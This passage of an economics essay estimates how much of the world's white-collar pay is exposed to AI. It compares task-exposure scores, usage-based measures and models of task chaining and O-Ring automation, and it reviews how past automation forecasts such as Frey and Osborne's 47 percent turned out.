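The human raters and GPT-4 were closer on average than on individual tasks, where they chose the same one of the three labels only 65.6 percent of the time. They disagreed most about tasks such as negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and counselling, where custom or regulation calls for a human. The human raters also knew little about many of the occupations and often saw only a general activity. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier handing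 over money and an online merchant emailing a receipt.

### From five tasks to dollars

Suppose the United States has 100,000 insurance claims handlers who earn $60,000 a year each, not including benefits or employer taxes. Their wage bill is $6 billion. In this invented occupation, they do five tasks:

| Task | Exposure | Type of task | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | Direct | Core | 10% |
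| Summarise repair reports | Direct | Core | 10% |
| Check claims against the insurer's records | With added software | Core | 25% |
| Interview claimants and settle disputes | None | Core | 40% |
| Inspect damaged property | None | Supplemental | 15% |

The simplest approach is to count each task equally. Two of the five tasks are directly exposed and one is exposed only with added software. Alpha counts only the first two and is 40 percent, beta adds half of the third and is 50 percent, and zeta adds all of it and is 60 percent. Eloundou and colleagues instead give tasks that O*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. Each core task then has a weight of two ninths, and beta rises to 56 percent. Weighting by working time lowers beta to 32.5 percent, because the directly exposed tasks take 20 percent of the time and the task that needs software takes 25 percent, half of which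 counts.

| Weighting | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Core tasks count double | $2.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Share of working time | $1.2 billion | $1.95 billion | $2.7 billion |

The same labels give exposed wages of $1.2 billion to $4 billion, depending on how tasks are weighted. Working time is the best of the three weights for estimating exposed wages because employers pay handlers for their hours. The other two give letter-writing as much weight as interviews, which take four times as long. Eloundou and colleagues found that barbers appeared fairly exposed, and attributed this to ignoring how important each task is to the job.

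Exposed wages are also larger than the wages AI would save. If AI exactly halved the time for the three exposed tasks, the handlers would save 22.5 percent of their hours, worth $1.35 billion, which is half the $2.7 billion in wages counted as exposed under zeta. An average of task scores also can't show whether the insurer would still need a handler for the rest of the job.

If the example also includes 300,000 delivery drivers who earn $40,000 each and have an exposure score of 5 percent, their wage bill is $12 billion, of which $600 million is exposed. Adding the handlers' $1.95 billion brings exposed wages to $2.55 billion out of $18 billion, or 14 percent. A simple average of the two occupations' scores would be 19 percent, and an average across workers would be 12 percent.

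The best-known results from *GPTs are GPTs* are shares of workers, not wages. About 80 percent of US workers are in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks are exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations where at least half are. The 19 percent includes everyone in an occupation with 51 percent of its tasks exposed and nobody in one with 49 percent. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, so the exposed share of wages should be higher than the average exposure across workers. Acemoglu's 20 percent figure for exposed tasks is a share of GDP.

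### How much credit to give unbuilt software

The half credit for added software has a large effect on the results. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested this in *Who Counts as Exposed?* by varying the credit from zero to full. They also had seven openly available AI models label all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version of O*NET.

The new labels assume a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs through the worker's own accounts, but has no custom connection to company systems. Each model read recent news and research about the task, along with facts about the workplace. It then split the task into steps and based the label on whichever step took most of the time. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations with a score above 50 percent.

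| Credit for tasks that need added software | 2023 GPT-4 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 labels, giving full credit instead of none to tasks that need added software or vision raises the number of exposed workers more than thirteenfold. GPT-4 put 41.4 percent of tasks in those groups, whereas the newer models put 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven newer models also found more direct exposure than GPT-4 did. One likely reason is that a 2026 chatbot already includes some of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023.

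Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give tasks that AI could do only with software nobody has built yet, but the purpose of the estimate can narrow the choice. An estimate of what AI could do in an office tomorrow should give these tasks no credit. Full credit makes more sense for an estimate of the wages AI could reach over several years, because companies have time to build the software. Half credit is a compromise that doesn't quite suit either purpose.

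The count also depends on the instructions. When the same seven models were not given the background material or told to split tasks into steps, their labels put 69 million workers above the line at half credit, instead of 39 million. Nobody has checked the new labels against the judgment of people who do the jobs, and the models that produced them are much smaller than the leading systems they were used to assess.

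The average exposure score changes less between the two sets of labels than the number of workers above a threshold does. At half credit, the average for the best-paid fifth of US workers is 49.8 percent with the 2023 labels and 49.3 percent with the 2026 labels. For the worst-paid fifth, it falls from 17.7 to 12.7 percent. Well-paid workers account for most of the wage bill, so the exposed share of wages probably changes less than the scores of individual occupations do.

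### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a project led from MIT with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives a widely quoted estimate that AI can perform skills worth 11.7 percent of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Computing and technology jobs, where AI use was most visible, account for only $211 billion of that, or 2.2 percent of US wages. Most of the rest is in administration, finance and professional services.

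Chopra and colleagues catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and programs that automate office procedures, instead of asking what a language model could do. A language model then matched the tools to the skills that 923 occupations require, and people reviewed the matches. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use an existing tool to do relevant tasks. The researchers weighted each skill by its importance to the occupation, then multiplied by employment and pay.

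An "overlap" between AI and human skills therefore means that a suitable tool exists. Chopra and colleagues did not test whether the tool's work would satisfy an employer or measure how many employers use it. The index also doesn't mean that AI can replace 11.7 percent of workers. The researchers give the example of financial analysts, who may hand over much of their document processing and routine analysis but keep their jobs.

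Chopra and colleagues describe the 11.7 percent estimate as both conservative and an upper bound. It's conservative because it covers only tools already on sale, leaving out robots and the abilities of new models that nobody has yet turned into products. It's an upper bound in another respect, because the method assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to all others. If a tool can extract figures from a retailer's invoices, the index may credit AI with handling documents in a hospital, where the records are confidential and in a different format. The actual figure could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

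The evidence for the index is limited. Chopra and colleagues sorted US states into three groups by exposure, and again by actual use of Anthropic's Claude. They found that 69 percent of states fell into the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. But this test used only the technology part of the index, the 2.2 percent, so it provides little evidence about the office work that makes up most of the 11.7 percent.

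Chopra and colleagues base their $1.2 trillion figure on a US wage bill of just over $9.4 trillion, well below the $12.97 trillion of wages and salaries in the 2025 national accounts. They used median pay, which is lower than average pay in most occupations because a few people earn far more than the rest. The $1.2 trillion is also nearly 13 percent of $9.4 trillion, not 11.7 percent, possibly because the 11.7 percent is an average across states.

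### Scores based on actual use

Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic matched work-related use of Claude in August and November 2025 to O*NET tasks. Under their formula, which Mouchel and colleagues reproduce, a task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the data and had a beta score of at least 0.5 on the 2023 labels. All other tasks score:

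0.5 + 0.5 × (share of use that is automated)

A task scores 0.7 if people hand it over to Claude completely in 40 percent of cases and work on it with Claude in the rest. Massenkoff and McCrory then averaged the task scores within each occupation, weighted by estimated working time. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports that the average occupation scored 0.08 and the highest 0.73.

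These scores are much lower than the 2023 averages for exposure, but they aren't a reliable lower bound. They leave out work that people do with other AI products, such as specialised legal research services. The requirement based on the 2023 labels also excludes any task that GPT-4 labelled unexposed, even if people now use Claude for it every day.

The formula also overstates use because it counts at least half of all the time workers spend on a task once that task appears a hundred times, which is only about 0.0025 percent of the traffic. If a million people each wrote one sales report a week and Claude helped with 200 of them, the task would still score at least 0.5. The 0.08 average is a much better measure of how widely AI use has spread across tasks than of how many hours of work involve AI.

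Usage data can help check the exposure labels. Mouchel and colleagues took 1,863 tasks that the 2023 labels rated as feasible for AI and tested how well those labels and newer ones ranked tasks with recorded Claude use above the others. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The 2023 labels scored 0.54 and the newer ones between 0.64 and 0.67. The older labels can separate office work from physical work, but they barely help predict which feasible tasks people will bring to an AI.

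Steele and Cruz built their own usage score, which adds ChatGPT data, and compared it with six earlier measures. The seven differed markedly, so they averaged five of them to advise people choosing careers. Averaging is reasonable for ranking occupations because it reduces the effect of an odd result from any one measure. It would not give a sound share of wages, since the measures cover different things, from recorded use to the wording of patents.

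### Exposure outside the United States

O*NET describes American jobs. For international comparisons, the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute built an index from nearly 30,000 tasks in the Polish system of occupations. They surveyed 1,640 workers about how far AI could automate a sample of the tasks, had experts review the answers, and used AI to score the remaining tasks.

The index sorts occupations by the average score of their tasks and how much those scores vary (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend?*). An occupation is in the highest of four exposed groups if nearly all of its tasks score high. If only some do, it is in a lower group, where AI is more likely to assist people than replace them.

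UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that one in four jobs is exposed to generative AI, though the underlying study expects most of these jobs to change rather than disappear. Only 3.3 percent of the world's workers are in the highest exposure group, according to Párraga Pérez's *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (2025), a summary for the EU's digital skills platform. With about 3.5 billion workers in the world, these shares correspond to roughly 880 million and 120 million people. The larger number is close to the estimated 890 million white-collar workers, though the two groups don't fully overlap. Both shares are of employment, not of tasks or pay.

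*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ILO scores but averages them across all workers in each of 141 countries. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing for lack of detailed data. The average is 0.37 in Luxembourg, 0.32 in the United States, 0.22 in India and 0.14 in Burundi. The two sources can't confirm each other because they report different statistics from the same set of occupation scores.

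National average exposure scores are hard to convert into wages. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69 percent of Burundi's score. Their individual scores are low, but they far outnumber the country's office workers. Multiplying Burundi's wage bill by its average score of 0.14 would therefore mostly count farm income as pay exposed to AI.

Murugan and colleagues report the share of wages that goes to managers, professionals, technicians and clerks, which is more useful here. These groups receive 74.2 percent of wages in the United States, where they hold 61 percent of jobs, and 30.4 percent in India, where they hold 14 percent. India's share is within the 25 to 40 percent assumed for countries outside the high-income group in the $30 trillion estimate. The American share is slightly above the 55 to 70 percent assumed for high-income countries, which suggests that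 the estimate for them isn't too high.

### The same task in different countries

Murugan and colleagues give an occupation the same exposure score in every country. Gmyrek and colleagues find that this overstates exposure in developing countries. Skills surveys show that workers there do much less non-routine analysis, the kind of work generative AI is best at, even in occupations with high scores. Many also lack the internet access needed to benefit from AI.

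Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a small Google model to assess 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for each of 124 economies, which produced more than 2.3 million labels. A task counts as exposed if current technology could take over a significant part of it in that country at an acceptable quality and cost. The exposed share of tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China.

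In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of task-country pairs (one task in one country) count as exposed on the US labels but not on the local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries. For example, software can do much of the work of checking who owns a piece of land where a registry keeps standard digital records, but not where the answer depends on what someone in the local land office knows.

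The Atlas covers every kind of automation, including robots and rule-based software. AI is central to about 35 percent of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. In South Sudan, 3.3 percent of tasks are exposed, so at the 35 percent rate AI would be central to only about 1 percent of all tasks. In China, 61.6 percent are exposed, and even at the 70 percent rate AI would be central to about 43 percent of all tasks. The country figures also count each O*NET task once, however many people do it and whatever they earn, so they aren't shares of wages.

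A language model might label few tasks in a poor country as automatable just because the country is poor. Garg and colleagues tested for this by comparing the labels with surveys of firms. Local scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries. Adding the local AI scores also improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23 European countries. The link with Claude use was very weak for single tasks and stronger for broad types of work. The general pattern across countries is therefore more trustworthy than any one label, such as the one for payroll work in Kenya.

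### Applying the shares to $30 trillion

The US estimates cover all workers, so they must be converted before they are applied to white-collar pay. If all the exposed work is white-collar, dividing the exposed share of US wages by 74.2 percent, the white-collar share of US wages, gives the exposed share of white-collar wages. The table does this for three of the sources and applies the results to the $30 trillion. Only the Iceberg figure was originally an estimate of wages. The others are averages across occupations, used here in place of wage shares.

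| Measure | US share | Share of white-collar pay | Amount of $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use, late 2025 | 8% | 11% | $3.2 trillion |
| Iceberg Index, 2025 | 11.7% | 16% | $4.7 trillion |
| Direct exposure, 2023 human labels | 14% | 19% | $5.7 trillion |
| Direct exposure and added software, 2023 human labels | 46% | 62% | $18.6 trillion |

The $3.2 trillion is a rough upper bound on the pay for work people were doing with Claude, because the formula counts at least half of the time spent on a task even if Claude was used for it very little. The figure leaves out other AI products. Anthropic's mid-2026 estimate for all AI use is 1.4 percent of US work, which the same conversion turns into about 2 percent of white-collar pay, or $0.6 trillion worldwide. Even this would be too high if office workers in other countries use AI less than Americans do.

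The main problem with the Iceberg figure of $4.7 trillion is that it reflects tools on sale in 2025, and AI has since become much better at long office tasks. The assumption that skills carry over between occupations raises the figure, but probably by less than a year of progress would add. The figure is more useful as a cautious estimate of what AI can already help with than as a limit on what it could reach.

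The $18.6 trillion estimate is the closest to an upper bound because it fully counts tasks that depend on software that did not exist in 2023. Some of the exposed tasks are done by people who don't work in offices, which makes the estimate too high. But weighting by pay would raise it, because better-paid occupations are more exposed, and the raters could not foresee everything that today's agents do. The estimate also includes all the pay for any task that AI could do in half the time. If AI saved exactly half the time on these tasks, the time saved would be worth $9.3 trillion.

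All four amounts assume that office work everywhere is as exposed as in the United States. The Atlas suggests this is badly wrong for the poorest countries, but high-income countries account for 71 to 83 percent of the money. If exposure outside the high-income group were half the American level, the $18.6 trillion would fall to between $16 trillion and $17 trillion. That reduction is far smaller than the difference between estimates that give full credit for added software and those that give none.

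## Whether automating most tasks automates the job

If AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in an occupation, employers won't necessarily spend 80 percent less on its wages. In most jobs, a change to one task affects others. For example, a mistake in a company's books carries over into its accounts and then into its tax return. Exposure averages don't account for these effects.

### Compounding errors and the cost of checking

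Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all be right, and AI has a 97 percent chance of getting each one right if it got the earlier ones right. Its chance of finishing the job without an error is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent. To reach 95 percent, AI would have to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time.

Checking can improve or worsen these odds. If a worker reviews every step and corrects nine errors in ten, the success rate rises to 94 percent. If the worker corrects only half of the errors, it rises to 74 percent. If the worker also introduces errors into 2 percent of the correct steps, it falls to 50 percent, which is worse than not checking.

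Human review sometimes does not improve AI output. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes an experiment in which Noy and Zhang let professionals use ChatGPT for short writing tasks. Those who edited its drafts spent an average of 3.3 minutes on them. On average, the group's work got no better grades than ChatGPT's unedited output.

Checking also takes time. If each of the 20 steps takes a person 10 minutes, the job takes 200 minutes by hand. Reviewing every step would take 60 minutes at three minutes per step, but 180 minutes at nine minutes per step, which would save almost no time. The worker could instead check only the finished job and have the AI start again whenever the result is wrong. The table shows the average checking time if each check takes 10 minutes and reveals any error.

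| AI's success rate per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 867 minutes |
| 90% | 12% | 82 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 12 minutes |

The break-even point is about 86 percent. At 80 percent, the worker would finish much sooner by hand, while at 90 percent AI saves more than half of the worker's time. A small improvement in AI can therefore determine whether it is worth using for the job.

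### Chains of tasks

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic model around the same calculation. They call a run of steps that AI completes without human review, followed by one check at the end, an AI chain. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, while a data scientist checks only the report. The expected human time is:

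time for one check ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵣ)

Each q is the probability that AI succeeds at one step. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but doesn't require another check.

A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better. In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI's success rates on them are 95, 30 and 90 percent. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives AI only the last one, and the work takes 35.4 units in total. Giving AI all three steps and checking the result takes 15.6 units, even though AI usually fails at the middle step.

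The order of the steps also matters. In another example, four steps take 28 units by hand. If the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, the firm can chain them and reduce the total to about 24. If harder steps separate them, using AI saves nothing. Demirer and colleagues contrast a lecturer, who can hand AI the research, slides and examples as one block, with a tutor, who does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions.

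For this reason, gains can arrive suddenly. The paper also models a two-step job as AI quality rises on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easier step, and human time falls from 14 units to 10.3. Above about 0.92, the firm has AI do both steps in sequence, and human time falls to 4 units when AI is perfect. The improvement from 0.92 to 1 saves 6.3 units, compared with 3.7 units for the larger improvement from 0.5 to 0.92.

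Over a longer period, firms can also change who does what. Demirer and colleagues assume that pay rises with the number of skills a job requires:

wage bill of a job = total skill required × (working time + handover time)

Giving each worker fewer tasks lowers the skill that each job requires, but passing work between people takes time. For example, professors wipe their own blackboards because finding a lower-paid worker to do it would interrupt the lecture. If AI does several adjacent steps, people no longer have to hand work over between them. The remaining jobs could become broader or narrower, and the model doesn't predict which.

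The model assumes that the final check takes the same time however many steps came before it, and that the worker always recognises a failure. Neither assumption is safe for a tax return, where a wrong figure can look as plausible as a correct one.

### When automation makes the remaining work more valuable

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, focus on what workers do with the time they save. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks, so one bad task ruins the whole:

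output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, sets out how this works. The quality of a task that a person does equals skill, a, times the hours spent on it. A worker who divides h hours equally among n tasks produces (ah/n)^n. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend all h hours on the others. Output rises if:

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k) > (ah/n)^n

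Output can rise even if the machines are somewhat worse at the automated tasks than the worker was, because the worker now does the remaining tasks better. The worker becomes more valuable to the firm, so pay may rise too.

A pay rise isn't certain, though. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans notes that the effect on pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker. The model also assumes that quality rises in proportion to the time spent. A lawyer who spends five times as long on a client's strategy may improve it, but probably won't make it five times as good.

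### An accountant in both models

Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on each small business client, two each on collecting records, classifying transactions, calculating tax, drafting the return and advising the client. AI can do the first four tasks, or 80 percent of the job.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the accountant still spends ten hours on the client. The table shows how good AI's work must be, compared with the accountant's earlier work, for output to rise. It also shows total output if AI's work is exactly as good.

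| Tasks AI does, out of five | AI quality needed | Output if AI is as good, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 46% | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 54% | 6.3 times |
| 4 | 67% | 5.0 times |
| 5 | 100% | 1.0 times |

These increases are too large to take literally. Spending a quarter more time on each of four tasks would hardly make an accountant's service worth 2.4 times as much. The last two rows are more informative, because they show that automating the final task removes all the benefit of the accountant's extra attention.

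Whether the firm would do that depends on what the attention is worth. If the client pays $1,000 and the accountant costs $600, including benefits and employer taxes, an AI that also gave equally good advice would let the firm charge the same fee and save $600. Leaving aside the cost of AI, the firm should keep the accountant only if ten hours of personal advice raise the value of the service by at least $600. But if AI's advice is worthless, the firm needs the accountant no matter how well AI does the other tasks.

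In Demirer and colleagues' model, the accountant gives the client the same service in less time. The next table assumes that AI succeeds at each of its four tasks 95 percent of the time and that the accountant still gives two hours of advice.

| How the accountant works | Hours per client | Pay per client at $60 an hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10.0 | $600 | – |
| One chain with a one-hour check | 3.2 | $194 | −68% |
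| Client meeting in the middle, so two chains with one-hour checks | 4.2 | $253 | −58% |
| One chain with a four-hour check | 6.9 | $415 | −31% |

The check might take four hours if the accountant has to trace each figure back to a receipt. AI does the same four tasks in all three cases, but the wage savings range from 31 to 68 percent.

Pay per client could fall by more than 80 percent if the firm redesigned the job. Suppose the skill for each of the five tasks adds $12 to the hourly rate, and checking the return takes only as much skill as one task. The firm could then pay someone $24 an hour, and pay per client would fall by 87 percent to $77. I expect such a cheap reviewer to be rare, because someone who can't prepare a tax return will miss many of the errors in one. If the reviewer needs all the accountant's skills, the rate stays at $60.

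Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which measure how much of a job's work AI could do, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. This is true when clients will pay for the better work that professionals can do with the time AI saves. But if clients only want a tax return filed, accountants will spend fewer hours on each one, and their total wages will depend on how many new clients lower prices attract.

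### When firms replace the worker

In both models, firms are more likely to keep the worker when an important task remains that AI does badly. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, extra time must also improve how well that task is done, while in Demirer and colleagues' model, people keep more of the work when AI's tasks are scattered or slow to check. Replacement becomes more likely when AI can handle the whole sequence of tasks and a quick check is enough. In a talk for Princeton BCF, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, compares the difference to that between cruise control and a self-driving car.

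Many jobs may never be fully automated. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, because nearly perfect AI costs so much more than good AI.

Imas adds that the number of tasks left affects whether a firm will invest. If automating a task costs $10 million, the firm can save its workers' whole wages when that is the only task they still do, but it still needs them when 19 others remain. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk, even if their average exposure is low. Workers in jobs with many tasks could still eventually face the sudden drop in pay that Restrepo's model allows when AI learns the last task.

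In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell gives another reason why change could be sudden. Doing one task often makes a person better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that AI could handle. An accountant might classify transactions by hand to learn about a client's business before advising on it. Automating a few tasks in a related group adds little to output, but automating the rest adds more.

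### The work that remains

Taking responsibility is the clearest example. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano points out that accountants sign audits that banks and regulators rely on, and face legal consequences if those audits are wrong. He contrasts them with bookkeeping clerks, who mostly record transactions and reconcile ledgers. The US government projects that employment will grow by 5 percent for accountants and auditors through 2034 and fall by 6 percent for the clerks. These forecasts show that government statisticians expect the distinction to matter, but not that it has protected accountants from AI.

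Legal responsibility may also protect few hours of human work. Where the law requires a human signature, signing takes little time, so one accountant could sign for many more clients if checking the work were quick.

People also supply information that nobody has written down. An accountant, for example, has to know to ask whether a family loan appears in the books as income, because the client may not mention it. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu studied a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to recognise what customers weren't saying openly and to keep disputes off social media. A manager there said that switching between AI and people for different parts of a conversation would take too much coordination. This fits Demirer and colleagues' account of handovers, though it is only one firm.

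Checking becomes a larger part of the job as AI does more of the other tasks. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes people moving into exception handling, validation and supervision when automation saves enough money. It also describes firms reversing automation because quality or reliability drops too far.

AI can do some of the checking. Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with other AI agents reviewing the text and comparing claims with sources. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the next was childish. Fable hadn't noticed these problems, though it fixed each one within minutes once he pointed it out. AI may therefore take over checking facts sooner than judging whether the work is what a client wants.

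### Tests of the models

Demirer and colleagues compared the order of tasks in many kinds of work with records of what people use Claude for. People used AI for consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, those next to steps that involved AI were more likely to involve it too. In jobs where the exposed steps were scattered, people used AI for fewer of them. This is good evidence that the position of a task matters. The study doesn't test the predictions about wages, and for most occupations the researchers had to use a language model to put the tasks in order.

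*Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment that supports Gans and Goldfarb's mechanism. Researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job, scanning purchases and collecting payment, and a version with one of those tasks automated. Cashiers put more effort into the remaining task. This shows that people can use freed attention productively, but scanning groceries is far simpler than advising a client, and more effort doesn't guarantee higher pay.

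Telephone switching shows how dependence between tasks can delay automation. Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began adopting it only in the late 1910s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) find that switching was tied to nearly every other part of the business, and that AT&T took decades to automate it.

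Online booking let customers separate the routine parts of a travel agent's work, flight searches and ticketing, from the rest. Silicon Continent reports that employment of travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. Those who remained moved into expensive, personalised trips, and weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Gans and Goldfarb would expect that rise, but the occupation's wage bill still fell by more than half relative to average private-sector pay.

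## How past automation forecasts turned out

Forecasters have usually expected automation to destroy more jobs, or destroy them sooner, than it did. But recent forecasts of what AI could do have mostly been too low.

### Keynes and the 1960s

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would work about 15 hours a week. He expected machines to temporarily remove jobs faster than people could find new uses for labour. Incomes have grown roughly as much as he expected. Working hours have fallen much less than he predicted, partly because people chose to buy more rather than work less. Most full-time employees still work 35 to 40 hours a week.

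In the 1950s and 1960s, some Americans warned that computers and industrial automation could cause massive job losses. Congress held hearings and a presidential commission wrote a multivolume report, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The issue faded when the economy sped up in the late 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent.

A narrower forecast from the same period was more accurate. Osborne and Frey (2018) point out in *Automation and the future of work* that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that routine jobs would decline, because programmers can easily write rules for them. He gave no date. Researchers at MIT later found that jobs with many routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980, though total employment kept growing.

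### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, had made the best-known modern estimate themselves. In 2013 they calculated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, over "perhaps a decade or two". They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about. They asked whether computers could do every task in each one, given enough data, and answered yes for 37.
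2. They picked nine O*NET ratings for abilities that machines lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. An algorithm learned how the ratings related to the 70 answers, then estimated the probability of full automation for 702 occupations.
4. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability of at least 70 percent as being at high risk.

*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) shows how much the share of jobs classed as at high risk of automation depends on the chosen cut-off. The share is 64 percent with a cut-off of 50 percent, but falls to 31 percent with a cut-off of 90 percent.

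The first step causes a bigger problem. The group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although both jobs involve interviewing staff and interpreting a company's records. It also assumed the necessary data would be available, but collecting information is a large part of many professional jobs. The algorithm reproduced the group's answers well, but this shows only that the answers were consistent.

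In one example Osborne and Frey give, experts judged waiters safe from automation, but the algorithm's classification of them as at risk overrode that judgment. Osborne and Frey regard the 2016 opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the algorithm was right. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

Osborne and Frey now say that their study "wasn't even a prediction" because, as the study itself stated, it estimated what machines could do and not how many jobs firms would actually automate. But Coelli and Borland note that the study also described occupations with a high probability of automation as likely to be replaced "relatively soon", which is a prediction. The study's 47 percent figure is the share of jobs at high risk. Those jobs tended to pay less than average, so the share of wages at risk was smaller.

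### Why other researchers found 9 or 14 percent

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation often do different tasks. They used an international survey in which workers describe their own tasks, and estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They then calculated a separate probability for each worker, and estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later used the same survey and estimated 14 percent on average and 10 percent for the United States.

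The lower figures also have flaws. Osborne and Frey object that the 9 percent estimate uses workers' sex, education and income, which makes a taxi driver with a doctorate appear safer from self-driving cars than one without. Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain much of the gap. The survey data sort people into only 39 broad occupational groups. Combining risky and safe occupations in one group pulls the probabilities towards the middle, so fewer jobs exceed 70 percent.

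The OECD's full results support this. In addition to the 14 percent of jobs above the 70 percent cut-off, 32 percent had a probability of automation between 50 and 70 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 50 percent would raise the OECD's figure from 14 to 46 percent and Frey and Osborne's from 47 to 64 percent. This would narrow the gap between them by nearly half, although the two estimates cover different countries.

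### What happened to the high-risk jobs

If the 47 percent figure is read as a forecast of job losses, about 65 million of the 138 million US jobs in the study would have disappeared by some time between 2023 and 2033. The US economy had 16 million more jobs in 2022 than in 2013, according to ITIF (2022), a technology think tank. Although 2033 is still years away, losses on that scale should have started to show.

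A growing economy can hide losses in particular occupations, so several researchers have compared high-risk jobs with safer ones. Coelli and Borland looked at the first five years after the study. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) used the OECD's own risk scores to compare the riskier and safer halves of 38 occupation groups. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) followed 70 US occupations through the pandemic.

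| Test | Where and when | Employment in riskier occupations | Employment in safer occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | United States, 2013–18 | +7% | +11% |
| OECD | 21 countries, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% |
| Broady and colleagues | United States, 2019–24 | −3% | +8% |

The riskier occupations did worse in all three tests, so the risk scores have some predictive value. But the gap in the first row is small enough to be due to chance, and the riskier occupations still grew in two of the tests. In the third, a moderate-risk group shrank by 6 percent, more than the high-risk group.

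Frey and Osborne's probabilities also add little to what economists already knew. Once Coelli and Borland separated routine from non-routine work and manual from mental work, the probabilities no longer helped to explain job growth. Office, administrative and sales jobs grew by only about 1 percent in those five years, while other work grew by 11 or 12 percent. Simon's 1960 forecast about routine jobs was therefore at least as useful as the 2013 forecast.

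High-risk occupations may also have been growing slowly long before 2013. *Will AI replace your job?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study by Wynne and Derr, checked for this by comparing each occupation's growth in 2003–13 with its growth in 2013–23. If computers had begun to replace people in the high-risk occupations after 2013, growth there should have slowed more than elsewhere, but the change in growth had no correlation with Frey and Osborne's scores.

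Results for single occupations vary enormously:

- Employment of US personal care aides, a high-risk job according to Frey and Osborne, nearly doubled to over 2 million between 2013 and 2018.
- Food preparation assistants had the highest risk in the OECD's list and the second-fastest growth.
- US telemarketers, also high-risk, lost 51 percent of their jobs between 2019 and 2024, and proofreaders lost 33 percent.
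- Over the same period, employment of models rose by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk occupations in Broady and colleagues' sample would have shrunk by about 6 percent on average instead of 3.

### McKinsey's half of all work

McKinsey Global Institute's 2017 report *Harnessing automation for a future that works* assessed work activities instead of whole jobs. It estimated that existing technology could automate about half of what the world's workers are paid to do, worth almost $15 trillion in wages, but could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations. It projected that half of all work activities would be automated by 2055, or up to 20 years earlier or later.

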